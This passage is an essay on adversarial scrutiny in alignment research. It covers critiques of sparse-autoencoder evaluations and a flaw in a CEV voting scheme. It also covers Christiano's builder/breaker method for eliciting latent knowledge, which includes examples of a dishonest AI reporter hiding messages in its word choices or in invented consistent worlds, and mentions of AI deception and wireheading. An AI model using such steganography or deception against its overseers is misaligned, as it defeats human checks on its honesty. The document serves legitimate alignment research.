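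In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) count more than 50 published defences that later researchers bypassed, and argue that work on language models risks repeating this pattern. They cite two early studies in which simple changes to an attack broke defences that had seemed robust. Two studies are weak evidence that the pattern is recurring, and most of the paper is a warning about the future.

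More troublingly, Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer outsiders to have the money or motivation to re-test other people's defences, because language models are expensive to run and automated attacks on them still did worse than skilled people at the time of writing. A bad defence could then keep its reputation for longer. They also see one advantage for defenders, which is that a separate system can check the meaning of text. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs have performed well.

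### Sparse autoencoders

Few people had built on the image defences by the time they failed. Sparse autoencoders are a closer parallel to an alignment agenda, because many researchers adopted them before anyone compared them thoroughly with simpler tools.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to make a language model's activations readable. A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a long list of directions and describes each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

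x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The d's are the learned directions, usually called features, and the z's are the amounts of each, and nearly all the z's are zero. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstructed activation. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. One autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, uses 73,728 features to describe activations that are each 2,304 numbers long.

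Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept the model actually uses. A safety researcher could then look for the feature for deception, for example, and watch when it becomes active. But the training formula doesn't reward matching the model's own concepts. Researchers had to hope that good reconstruction with few features would produce that match, and they had no list of the true concepts to check against.

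Early results were exciting. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* appeared in September 2023, and researchers at Anthropic published similar work within weeks. In small models, the two groups found features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terms. During 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large free collection of autoencoders. Many other researchers proposed better designs, which they mostly judged by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct activations from a few features.

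In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (January 2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on ordinary language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random model has learned nothing, so its features should be harder to interpret. To measure this, the researchers had a language model describe each feature and then test how well the description predicted when the feature was active. In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The usual scores did not capture that features from random models tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those from trained models became more abstract in later layers.

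A month later, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether the features improved probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect something, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. On each of 113 datasets, they tried several standard probes and kept whichever did best on validation data. They then repeated the selection with autoencoder-based probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder-based probe was selected on 14 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance on unseen data. Adding them gave no meaningful improvement when data was scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

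The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to win and had expected better results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they wrote that promising results had "initially tricked" them several times, until they found a stronger baseline and the advantage disappeared.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, some of whose members had built Gemma Scope, reported similarly disappointing results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with tricks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about twenty features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

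Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their own experiment alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had found similar problems with other uses of the method. They suspected that the field had invested too much in it. They kept it as a tool for investigating strange behaviour, since it had already helped them find formatting differences that were distorting their data. After more than a year of work by many groups, they still found it "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

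Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the random comparison from the language model to the autoencoder itself. They set parts of it to random values and either froze them or let them change only slightly during training. The partly random versions came close to the fully trained ones on the standard measures:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
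|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The comparison is a little less damning than it looks in the table. The reconstruction figure of 0.79 comes from a version whose features could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting directions, so they still had considerable room to learn. Versions with a fully frozen part explained only about 0.6 of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues described their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

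The researchers also made artificial data with known features. On the more realistic version of this data, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore score well on reconstruction without finding most of the true features.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the field's standard set of tests, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. On one of those two, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished similar designs. On the others, a design could easily come first by chance in a single run. Researchers had been choosing between designs based on small differences in such scores, then building on the winners. The most reliable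 measure Chanin found was based on the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled to challenge sparse autoencoders.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that the critics tested them on the wrong job. A probe trained on labelled examples can detect a known concept, but a list of features is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2026 ICML position paper, makes this case. The reply is reasonable, and Smith and colleagues had themselves listed generating hypotheses among the method's more promising uses. But its claim is narrower than the one that attracted people in 2023, and discoveries are harder to score than classifications.

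*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes sparse autoencoders as a widely used tool. It reports that training on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) gives much of the performance of training on 500 million, though getting the same features from separate training runs takes more data. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the task and on what researchers compare the autoencoder with. Removing the features that indicate language helped one search system match texts by meaning across languages. But in a test of making a model answer in a chosen language, a simpler method scored 84.5 and the autoencoder version scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers of the model, so Lamsiyah and colleagues do not attribute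 the whole gap to the autoencoder.

### Could the same tests have come a year earlier?

Most of what the 2025 tests needed already existed in early 2024. Researchers had used linear probes since 2016. The language models that Heap and colleagues randomised had been public since 2023, as had a method for scoring descriptions of features. Computing time was not a serious obstacle to a small version either, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Some people were also asking the right question, as in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, which appeared in May 2024.

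Other parts would have been harder to do earlier. Kantamneni and colleagues relied on large collections of ready-made autoencoders released in the second half of 2024. Heap and colleagues used a cheap scoring method from the same year because the 2023 version was expensive. A group working in early 2024 could have trained its own autoencoders and run a smaller study, but the method's supporters could fairly have replied that better designs were on the way.

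An early test could also have given the wrong answer. In 2023, Anthropic researchers compared a trained model with a random one, and the trained model scored clearly better. But their model had only one layer. When Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on models of different sizes, random models scored relatively poorly when small but nearly caught up with trained ones as size increased. The 2023 check was sensible and early, but the one-layer model turned out not to be representative. The mistake was not repeating the check as researchers moved to much larger models.

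A determined attack in early 2024 would probably have exposed the weak scores, and might have saved some of the effort spent that year on improving them. It would have been less likely to settle whether sparse autoencoders were worth pursuing, which people still dispute after nearly two years of hard testing. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies in which the method had failed to help on a practical task. Finding such failures earlier would have been useful even if it had not settled the question.

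### A flaw in a proposal that nobody had built

A flaw can also go unnoticed for years without doing much harm. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal that a very powerful AI should do, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. People would still disagree, so Parliamentarian CEV gives each person a delegate, and the delegates negotiate over what the AI should do.

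Critics of this version point out that its rules give extra power to people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and the most power to those who want to do the most harm. This happens because each delegate has a random chance of taking sole control if the negotiations fail. Yudkowsky accepted the objection and described it on a reference page on CEV in 2023.

Suppose one of 10,000 delegates wants to torture all the others. An outcome chosen by an ordinary delegate would be worth 10 to each of the others, and one chosen by the cruel delegate would be worth −100,000. If the talks fail, each of the others can expect 0.9999 × 10 − 0.0001 × 100,000, which is almost exactly zero. They would therefore accept almost any deal worth more than zero to them, including one that gives the cruel delegate part of what he wants, whereas a kind delegate has no such threat to bargain with.

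The philosopher Nick Bostrom originally designed the rules for a parliament that helps one person act when unsure which ethical theory is correct, with a delegate for each theory. Ethical theories rarely demand that other theories suffer, so the advantage did no harm there. It became dangerous when the delegates stood for billions of people, some of whom want others to suffer.

According to the critics, nobody noticed the flaw for many years, though the proposal was fairly prominent. That is hard to verify, because someone may have seen the problem without publishing it, and the critics use the case to argue for more work like their own. If they are right, the case is awkward for the security mindset, since the flaw lasted for years in a proposal closely associated with that mindset's strongest advocate. Finding faults in such proposals was nobody's project, and nobody was rewarded for it.

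The delay appears to have done very little harm. Nobody had built an AI to follow the proposal, and a few paragraphs were enough to warn people about it. The critics mention a separate proposal from 2023 with similar rules and a related problem, so the flaw may have begun to spread. A reader could have found the flaw with pencil and paper at any time, without better models or data. If someone had implemented the proposal first, the harm would have been enormous.

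### Do late fixes cost more?

Software engineers have a well-known rule that errors are far more expensive to fix when they are found late. It comes largely from Barry Boehm, whose 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* plotted the cost of fixing an error against the stage at which the project found it. On large projects, an error in the requirements could cost about 100 times as much to fix after delivery as at the start. Boehm and Victor Basili later put the ratio closer to five for small, non-critical systems.

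In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies and colleagues looked for this effect in records from 171 software projects carried out between 2006 and 2014 and did not find it. Issues resolved in later phases did not take consistently or substantially more effort than issues resolved soon after they were introduced. Menzies and colleagues suggested that the effect might be a relic of older ways of working that now appears only in certain projects.

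Their result is a good reason not to quote Boehm's factor of 100 as a general law, but it applies only partly to alignment. The projects all used a disciplined method in which engineers review their work early and log their defects, which may have kept the worst errors from lasting. The study also measured the effort of resolving individual issues, not the effort of abandoning a design or persuading everyone who has adopted it to do the same. Most software defects are local, so a programmer can correct one without rethinking the whole program, whereas Yudkowsky is worried about false assumptions that everything else depends on.

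The cases from AI research also suggest that the length of the delay matters less than how much people build in the meantime. The flaw in Parliamentarian CEV remained for years and did almost no harm, while weak measures of sparse autoencoders influenced the design of many new ones within a year or two. A group that must postpone an attack can reduce the damage by limiting what depends on the scheme, which is also one purpose of a design review. The owner of the chemical plant could do this by keeping her inspectors until the outsiders have finished.

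## Alternating between proposing and breaking

Delaying adversarial scrutiny is harmful when people build for months or years on a scheme that nobody has tried to refute. Some researchers avoid this by having no long exploratory phase. In *My research methodology* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, describes his work as alternating between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He looks for failures himself, starting while the scheme is still vague.

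Christiano wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, where an AI system strategically deceives its developers and resists their attempts to correct it. He is looking for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of this happening, whatever neural networks turn out to learn. The method must also be competitive, which means producing a system about as useful as careless training would, at a similar cost.

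### Christiano's procedure

At any time, Christiano has several schemes in mind, along with stories about how they could fail. His next step depends on how well the schemes hold up against those stories.

| Where the work stands | What Christiano does next |
|---|---|
| He knows no failure story for a whole class of schemes | Looks for one that would defeat the entire class |
| He looks and still can't find one | Adds detail to the scheme, since a concrete scheme is easier to break |
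| A precise scheme has survived every attempt | Implements it and sees how it works in practice |
| Every scheme looks doomed | Designs a new one to handle the known failure stories |
| Every scheme looks doomed and he has no new ideas | Adds detail to the failure stories, to see whether they contradict themselves or known facts |
| The stories hold up and he still has no new ideas | Tries to combine them into an explanation of why alignment could be impossible |

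He would count such an explanation as a kind of success, because it might show what any working method must assume about the world.

Failure stories can also be flawed. One of Christiano's schemes would search for a model of the world that people can understand and use to check what an AI is doing. He imagined an AI that defeated this by simulating the world atom by atom. That story was impossible, because the AI's own computer would have to be part of the simulation. He then found a more complicated version that still broke the scheme, in which the AI reasons in terms unfamiliar to people. If a story conflicts with something he believes about the world, he may write that belief down as an assumption and drop every story that violates it.

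A reader of the post recognised the procedure as a form of counterexample-guided search, a technique from research on programming languages. The goal is a scheme x that is safe in every plausible world y:

∃x ∀y P(x, y)

Here P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. Testing every scheme in every world would take too long, so the searcher keeps a list of worlds that have broken earlier schemes. She finds a scheme that is safe in every world on the list, then looks for a new world where it fails. If she finds one, she adds it to the list and looks for another scheme. She stops when she has a scheme that is safe in every world.

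A computer can sometimes prove that no such world exists, but Christiano could only report that he had looked hard and not thought of one. He expects, at best, convincing arguments rather than a proof of safety, along with a few years of unsuccessful attempts to find a failure story, followed by a much larger amount of practical work.

### Why one failure story is enough

Christiano rules out a scheme if he can tell any plausible story in which it becomes egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive, whether or not he thinks the story is likely. In one of his stories, people train an AI with their ratings of predicted videos, and the AI learns to fake the videos. He thought this would probably happen eventually, and although he was far from certain, he moved on to other schemes.

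This strict standard makes the work faster. Thinking of one way a scheme could fail is often easier than predicting how it will usually behave, which depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet. Christiano can also use very simple imaginary cases, because a scheme meant to work everywhere has to work in those too. One commenter doubted that the standard helps, since handling every plausible failure story might still require understanding the system's behaviour. Christiano replied that researchers could iterate quickly until failure stories became hard to find, and that they were still far from that point.

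He also has a reason specific to alignment. A method that works on systems about as capable as people might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to find another.

Wrongly rejecting a scheme because of one story about how it could fail does less harm than it might seem, because Christiano concludes only that the scheme can't handle the worst case, and he keeps its parts for later use. A reader of his post quoted similar advice from the computer scientist Nancy Lynch on proving that a task is impossible. Lynch and her colleagues often alternated between working on the proof and looking for an algorithm, since the task might turn out to be possible.

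Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised a harder problem in the comments. Someone can always claim that the designers will overlook a situation that later arises, and that the model will have learned a rule that fails there. This story is plausible for every scheme, so it would rule them all out. Christiano replied that he wants to know what the rule and the situation are, and why the result is a catastrophe. He adds detail wherever the story looks doubtful, and after a limited number of attempts he accepts it as plausible. He agreed that this takes discretion, and Shah said he could not apply the method himself. A group that used it without Christiano's judgement might reject nearly everything.

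Christiano's history also suggests that noticing a flaw early does little good until someone has time to investigate it. His proposal of iterated amplification would have AI assistants help people judge difficult work by splitting it into easier pieces. Shah recalled an objection from about 2016 that this would struggle with translation if each person involved knew only one of the languages. Christiano remembered discussing the example in 2016, but until mid-2017 he still thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he thought it needed fundamental additions. He had moved to applied work in the meantime, and he said there had been too many possibly broken parts to give each the attention it deserved. These are one person's recollections of a period before he published the method.

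### The diamond in the vault

ARC's best-known use of the method is on the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, which ARC calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system looks for plans whose predicted videos people would rate highly. A plan could earn a high rating by protecting the diamond, or by putting a picture of it in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one.

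If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show the picture, its activations must somehow reflect the trick. ARC wants to train a reporter, like the one in the chemical plant, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

Christiano and colleagues describe their research as a game between a builder, who proposes schemes, and a breaker, who looks for counterexamples. The builder first proposes to train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence, and hopes that it will also answer harder ones honestly. The breaker then describes a world where this could fail. In that world, the predictor and the people reason with different Bayes nets, which are networks of possible facts linked by probabilities.

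Next, the builder explains that a good reporter there, called the direct translator, would translate the predictor's facts into human terms. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead, called the human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after watching the video. It corresponds to the reporter that imitated the inspectors, and it does well in training for the same reasons. The builder can still argue that the breaker's world is implausible or ask for more detail. If the builder wins that argument, the breaker needs a new counterexample. Otherwise, the builder needs a new scheme.

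The hired outsiders had to build a simulated plant to demonstrate this flaw. Christiano and colleagues needed only a few diagrams, and they claim they can test many schemes on paper in the time it would take to implement one.

### A repair and a harder counterexample

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new schemes, and many entrants tried to exploit a difference between the two reporters. Suppose two plans lead to the same video, but the diamond is stolen in only one of them. The direct translator gives different answers for the two plans, while the human simulator gives the same answer. Some entrants therefore wanted to reward reporters whose answers varied more. As ARC's *ELK prize results* explains, a dishonest reporter could pass this test by varying its answers at random.

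A more popular idea was to reward variation only if it was useful. Developers would train a second AI to do some task, most commonly guessing the predictor's activations, with the help of the reporter's answers. They would reward the reporter according to how well the second AI did. Honest answers contain information about what is happening in the vault, so they should help.

The breaker first replied with steganography, hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. "Yes, it's there" and "It's there, yes" mean the same to a person, but a reporter could use the choice between them to send the second AI a 1 or a 0. It could also use a code to choose its answers to questions that people were unsure about. Its answers would be very useful to the second AI without being honest.

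Entrants fixed this mainly by restricting the wording, for example to a few possible answers, and by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another, so that the reporter could not invent each one separately.

The breaker then needed a more elaborate trick. A dishonest reporter could choose an imaginary world that fitted both the video and its own other answers, and use the choice of world as its code. It might, for example, vary its account of the dark side of the moon, which nothing in the vault could contradict. Excluding questions about the moon would not be enough, because when someone may have tampered with the camera, the footage also leaves many things in the vault uncertain, including whether any tampering took place. The reporter could then answer the question about tampering, the one that matters, in whatever way suited its code.

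Encoding a message in a consistent imaginary world may take too much computation, so for this counterexample the breaker has to assume that some worlds make it easy. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, whereas it thought that choices of wording would almost always be available. It therefore gave prizes to schemes that survived the wording trick and only honourable mentions to those that didn't.

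### The prize as data

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* generally required a winning scheme to handle every counterexample ARC had already described, so that the breaker would have to "specify something new" to defeat it. In terms of counterexample-guided search, a scheme had to be safe in every world on the list, but it could win even if ARC then found another to add.

The rule lets a group recognise progress on a problem it hasn't solved. It also stops the breaker from dismissing a repaired scheme with an old objection. If each new counterexample depends on a stranger world than the last, the builders may be making progress. They can also ask whether all those strange features could occur together, and ARC accepted arguments that some were impossible or inconsistent.

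ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 that ARC had offered for a scheme that was new to it and either especially promising or breakable only with a new idea.

ARC grouped about 90% of the submissions into a few families, based on the counterexamples that defeated them. More than half of the winners it listed by family had proposed some version of making the reporter useful to another AI. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The proposals converged more than ARC had expected.

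Convergence might mean that ARC had already found most of the promising ideas within reach, but the entrants were not independent. They worked from ARC's own account of the problem, and ARC stated in the rules which directions it found most interesting. ARC also judged the contest, and it acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves. Even so, a group that keeps receiving the same few schemes from new people has some evidence that further exploration within the same framing will add little.

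### A few days at a time

In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, divides this work into four modes: deciding what should happen in realistic cases, translating that into simple cases, writing an algorithm that handles the simple cases, and finding cases where the algorithm does the wrong thing. He says it is common to spend a day or two in one mode, but he would start to worry after about three days without switching. In practice the modes overlap, and only the emphasis changes.

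This is far shorter than the three months or a year in the grant experiment proposed earlier, but Xu still warns researchers to be sceptical of the feeling that an algorithm is "intuitively broken", and to keep working until they can state exactly why it fails. Requiring an exact reason would protect a new scheme from a respected colleague's vague doubts. A precise objection also shows the builder what to repair.

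Xu also recommends "potshot" algorithms, which are direct attempts at the real problem before anyone understands it well. He puts most of the schemes in the ELK report in this group. The authors had thought one had a real chance of working. None did, but the failures showed them where the main difficulties were.

One reader objected that advice like Xu's would have kept Darwin off the *Beagle*. Darwin spent five years travelling as a naturalist without a theory to test. After he noticed that species change, he took about another year and a half to arrive at natural selection. For much of that time he could not have shown the concrete progress that Xu expects every few days or weeks. Xu had said at the start that he was describing one way to do one kind of research, but the reader worried that people would take it as general advice for alignment theory.

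The objection is fair, and it suggests the right pace depends on how long a test takes. Two people with a diagram can break a reporter in an afternoon, but a group comparing sparse autoencoders has to train them first. Darwin's case is harder because he was still looking for the right question, so a breaker would have had nothing definite to attack.

### Builder and breaker as partners

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski treats the game as cooperative and thinks it is a mistake to see it as a fight. Both players want a plan that avoids catastrophe, but each is responsible for different errors. Presumably the builder guards against rejecting a good plan, and the breaker guards against accepting a bad one.

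A good breaker tries to help the proposer. Demski wants counterexamples that defeat a proposal's central idea and rule out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can offer only a small technical objection, Demski takes that as a good sign, because it suggests that the informal plan is plausible and now needs more detail.

Demski also warns against reading a breaker's statements as predictions. For example, alignment researchers often discuss wireheading, in which an AI seizes control of its own reward signal. Demski argues that the reward signal can't rule this out, since an AI that wants the intended result and one that wants the reward may behave identically in training. A newcomer might mistake such discussion for confidence that wireheading will happen.

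The builder and breaker can also weigh a failure story by its probability, combined with that of any similar stories the breaker could easily add, instead of assuming the worst case. If a builder's plan needs at least one of several coin flips to come up heads, the breaker can point out that they might all come up tails. With ten coins, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which could be too high for a plan meant to prevent a catastrophe, but with billions of coins the builder can safely ignore it.

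Demski's version combines the two kinds of scrutiny. The breaker looks for a decisive failure, as an adversary would, but benefits when the scheme improves. If Curhan and colleagues' results on criticism among cooperating people apply here, the breaker's criticism should discourage new ideas less than a rival's would. But a breaker who benefits from improvements also has less reason than a rival to keep looking for failures when the scheme seems to be holding up.

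### The contorted corner

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, made the main objection in the comments on Demski's post. He argued that the game encourages people to keep assuming speculative dangers until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Each counterexample rules out some simple schemes, and the builder replies with a more complicated one, so the work may eventually stop addressing the real problem.

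Turner's example is an AI that learns from a large body of data and then gets a reward whenever it approaches a diamond. A breaker would say that the AI might come to value the reward and manipulate the people who give it. Turner thought the AI might well come to value diamonds instead, if it already had a concept of a diamond and had not modelled its own training in detail. Which happens depends on details of machine learning that researchers can study. He complained that people conclude from the breaker's story that simple reward training can't work, when they should ask under what conditions the story would come true.

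Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument. He compared the game to a search in which people form rough guesses about many options, examine the promising ones, and return to neglected ones when they get stuck. Players who treat every counterexample as final are playing badly. If a counterexample depends on something an experiment could settle, the builder can run that experiment next.

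Turner accepted much of this. He said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, and he agreed that the neglect of experiments was most of his point. He and Demski still disagreed about how much experiments could show. Demski admitted a bias against them, because he doesn't see how to generalise with confidence from today's systems to far more capable ones. So part of their dispute reflects the division between optimists and pessimists about present evidence, which the rules of a game can't resolve.

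Turner's objection is stronger against Christiano's worst-case version than against Demski's probabilistic one. By the time of the prize, a scheme had to work even if the translation was extremely complex, the predictor was enormous but had a short description, and imitating people took little computation. ARC did not claim that real networks would have all these features. Christiano and colleagues answer that a scheme that fails in simple cases is unlikely to succeed in messier ones, which is reasonable but unproven. Christiano can also relax these requirements by adding an assumption about the world, but one commenter thought alignment researchers in general were far too reluctant to do so.

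In 2023, a breaker could have objected, without running an experiment, that the training of sparse autoencoders doesn't reward finding the model's own concepts. Under Christiano's rule, that objection would have immediately ruled them out as a worst-case solution, but it could not have shown how often they fail to find those concepts in practice.

### Who attacks the agenda?

Alternation largely removes the long delay before anyone attacks a scheme, but the attackers usually share the agenda's assumptions. The teams that proposed defences for image classifiers also attacked their own work, and often stopped too soon. ARC brought in outsiders within weeks of publishing its report, but it asked them mainly for schemes, paid more for those that came with a new counterexample, and did most of the breaking itself. It did not ask anyone to show that ELK is the wrong problem or that the worst case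 is the wrong target.

Christiano had doubts about the agenda. In 2021, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. If an agenda isn't working, his procedure is to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment could be impossible. But he sets no limit on how long to look for new schemes first, so a group could alternate between proposing and breaking schemes every few days for years without questioning its central hypothesis.

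A group could use a forecast to set a date for adversarial scrutiny. In the ELK report, Christiano gave a 25% chance that progress within a year would qualitatively change the picture. A group with a similar forecast could agree in advance to invite outsiders to attack the whole agenda if the year passed without that progress. But at 25%, the progress probably wouldn't come even if the agenda were sound, so its absence would justify an attack and not much more.

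In the chemical plant, two colleagues playing builder and breaker could have discovered in the first week that the reporter might imitate the inspectors. They could then have spent two years inventing penalties and breaking them without finding a rule for when to hire the outsiders.

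## First signal: the proposal is precise enough to be broken

The two colleagues at the chemical plant would have a reason to stop and bring in outsiders once their scheme was specific enough for an attack on it to have a clear result.

Suppose the group has promised only that the reporter will be "honest about the plant". The outsiders hide a leak and the reporter misses it. The group explains that honesty meant reporting what the first model was sure of, and that the model had probably only half detected this leak. The outsiders make the leak bigger, and the group replies that it had always meant to retrain the reporter for big leaks. The group may be replying in good faith, but it never decided what honesty meant, so each reply fits the original promise.

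The outsiders can also go wrong by filling in the gap themselves. They might assume that the reporter is supposed to explain every decision the first model makes, and spend three months showing that it can't, even though the group never claimed it could. People who hear only that the reporter failed may then wrongly reject the group's actual scheme.

### What a hard attack needs

Four things have to exist before an attack of this kind can teach anyone much.

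| What must exist | In the chemical plant | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| A stated claim | Whenever the first model has detected a leak, the reporter answers that there is one | The defenders decide what they meant after they see the result |
| Listed assumptions | The first model's activations contain the facts about leaks in a readable form | The defenders blame an assumption that nobody had written down |
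| A case that would count as failure | The first model compensates for a leak and the reporter denies that there is one | Critics and defenders argue about whether anything failed |
| A version that will not change during the attack | The reporter as it stood on 1 March, for three months | The critics attack a version that the group has already replaced |

None of this has to be mathematical, and a page of plain English may be enough. The group doesn't have to believe the claim either. It can repair the reporter as soon as the three months are over and keep working on a copy in the meantime.

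Builders and breakers who work together can manage with less than the full list, because the breaker can ask what the builder meant and the builder can change the scheme after every counterexample. The list matters more when the critics are strangers whose pay depends on the result.

### Tests that came too soon in psychology

Psychologists have tested ideas that were not ready to be tested. After many published findings turned out to be unreliable, reformers asked researchers to preregister their studies by writing down the prediction and the analysis before collecting data. *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses* (Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues, 2020) argues that the new rules exposed an older problem, because researchers could not fill in the forms. To choose a sample size, for example, they needed to know how large an effect their theory predicted. Often they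 had no idea, and many put down a conventional "medium effect size".

Scheel and colleagues use the psychologist Paul Meehl's term "derivation chain" for the series of premises that leads from a theory to something a researcher can observe. To test whether social exclusion makes people more sensitive to pain, a researcher has to assume that the experiment makes participants feel excluded, that it doesn't affect their sensitivity in some other way, and that they do the task as intended. If the result is negative, the theory might still be right, because any of these assumptions could be wrong.

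The concepts themselves can be too loose. Cognitive psychologists used "priming" for effects that lasted seconds, and social psychologists borrowed the word for effects that supposedly lasted months. When a finding fails to replicate, its defenders sometimes point to a detail that the second team changed, even though the original theory did not specify that the detail mattered. This is the same reply that the hypothetical chemical plant group gave about half-detected leaks.

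Scheel and colleagues recommend defining concepts, checking measures and finding out where an effect occurs before running a formal test. They base their claim that even motivated researchers can't state their predictions largely on their own experience, so it is hard to know how common the problem is. Alignment researchers also need less preparation for some attacks. A single coherent counterexample can refute a worst-case claim, with no need to choose a sample size. But the critic still needs to know what the claim's terms mean and which assumptions to respect.

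Some philosophers think that being open to criticism is part of what makes research worth doing. In *Sins of Inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa (2021) discuss pursuit, roughly in Laudan's sense of spending resources to develop an idea. They describe research as a practice of asking and answering questions, with norms for both, and hold that criticism arises when someone breaks those norms. One of their examples is the review of grant applications. On their account, a reviewer could object that an alignment agenda doesn't say what would answer the question it asks, without claiming that the agenda is wrong.

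### ARC's plan after the prizes

ARC took about three years to state a precise claim for its main agenda. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recalls that ELK, the subject of the 2022 prizes, made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models.

ARC's next plan, which Jacob Hilton of ARC describes in *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, was to find mathematical explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. These explanations would be less strict than proofs. Mathematicians have long used such arguments. For example, they believed without a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, because this is what one would expect if primes were scattered more or less at random. ARC hoped that a computer could find these explanations for a network automatically. They could be as large as the network, and no human would need to understand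 them.

ARC had two main uses in mind: estimating the probability of a very rare and catastrophic output without waiting for one to occur, and detecting when a network had produced a normal-looking answer through an abnormal mechanism, as with the faked picture of the diamond. ARC calls the second use mechanistic anomaly detection.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, an early account of the plan, divides the work into three parts: defining what an explanation is, finding explanations of important behaviour, and checking whether a particular piece of behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third parts within six months, but admitted it had no simple reason to think the second would be feasible.

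Dmitry Vaintrob, an outside researcher, wrote a long objection to Hilton's overview. He thought ARC's ideas were useful but saw no strong evidence that they belonged at the foundation of such a large plan. He compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who wants to derive all of physics from cellular automata, simple grids of cells that change by fixed rules. Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read and said he could not fully rebut it. He ranked versions of ARC's position by how specific they were. He was comfortable defending the least specific, roughly that explanations of networks should be mathematical, but thought the most specific probably went too far. He added that ARC's research had been moving in a "less specific" direction.

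Hilton was candid, and it is sensible to withdraw a claim that goes too far. But his answer also shows why a hard attack would have achieved little at that point. Vaintrob could weaken specific versions of the position, but the version Hilton was ready to defend was too general to test.

### An insider's critique

The most detailed criticism came from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of the agenda. ARC recommended his three posts, *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, to its readers.

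Soon after he joined ARC, Matolcsi volunteered to write public descriptions of its plans. He kept putting this off because he could never describe them quite as Christiano and Xu, who understood them best, would have. When he published in 2025, he warned that he had probably misrepresented some of their views. If an employee could not state the plan after more than a year, an outsider would have had little chance of attacking the right one.

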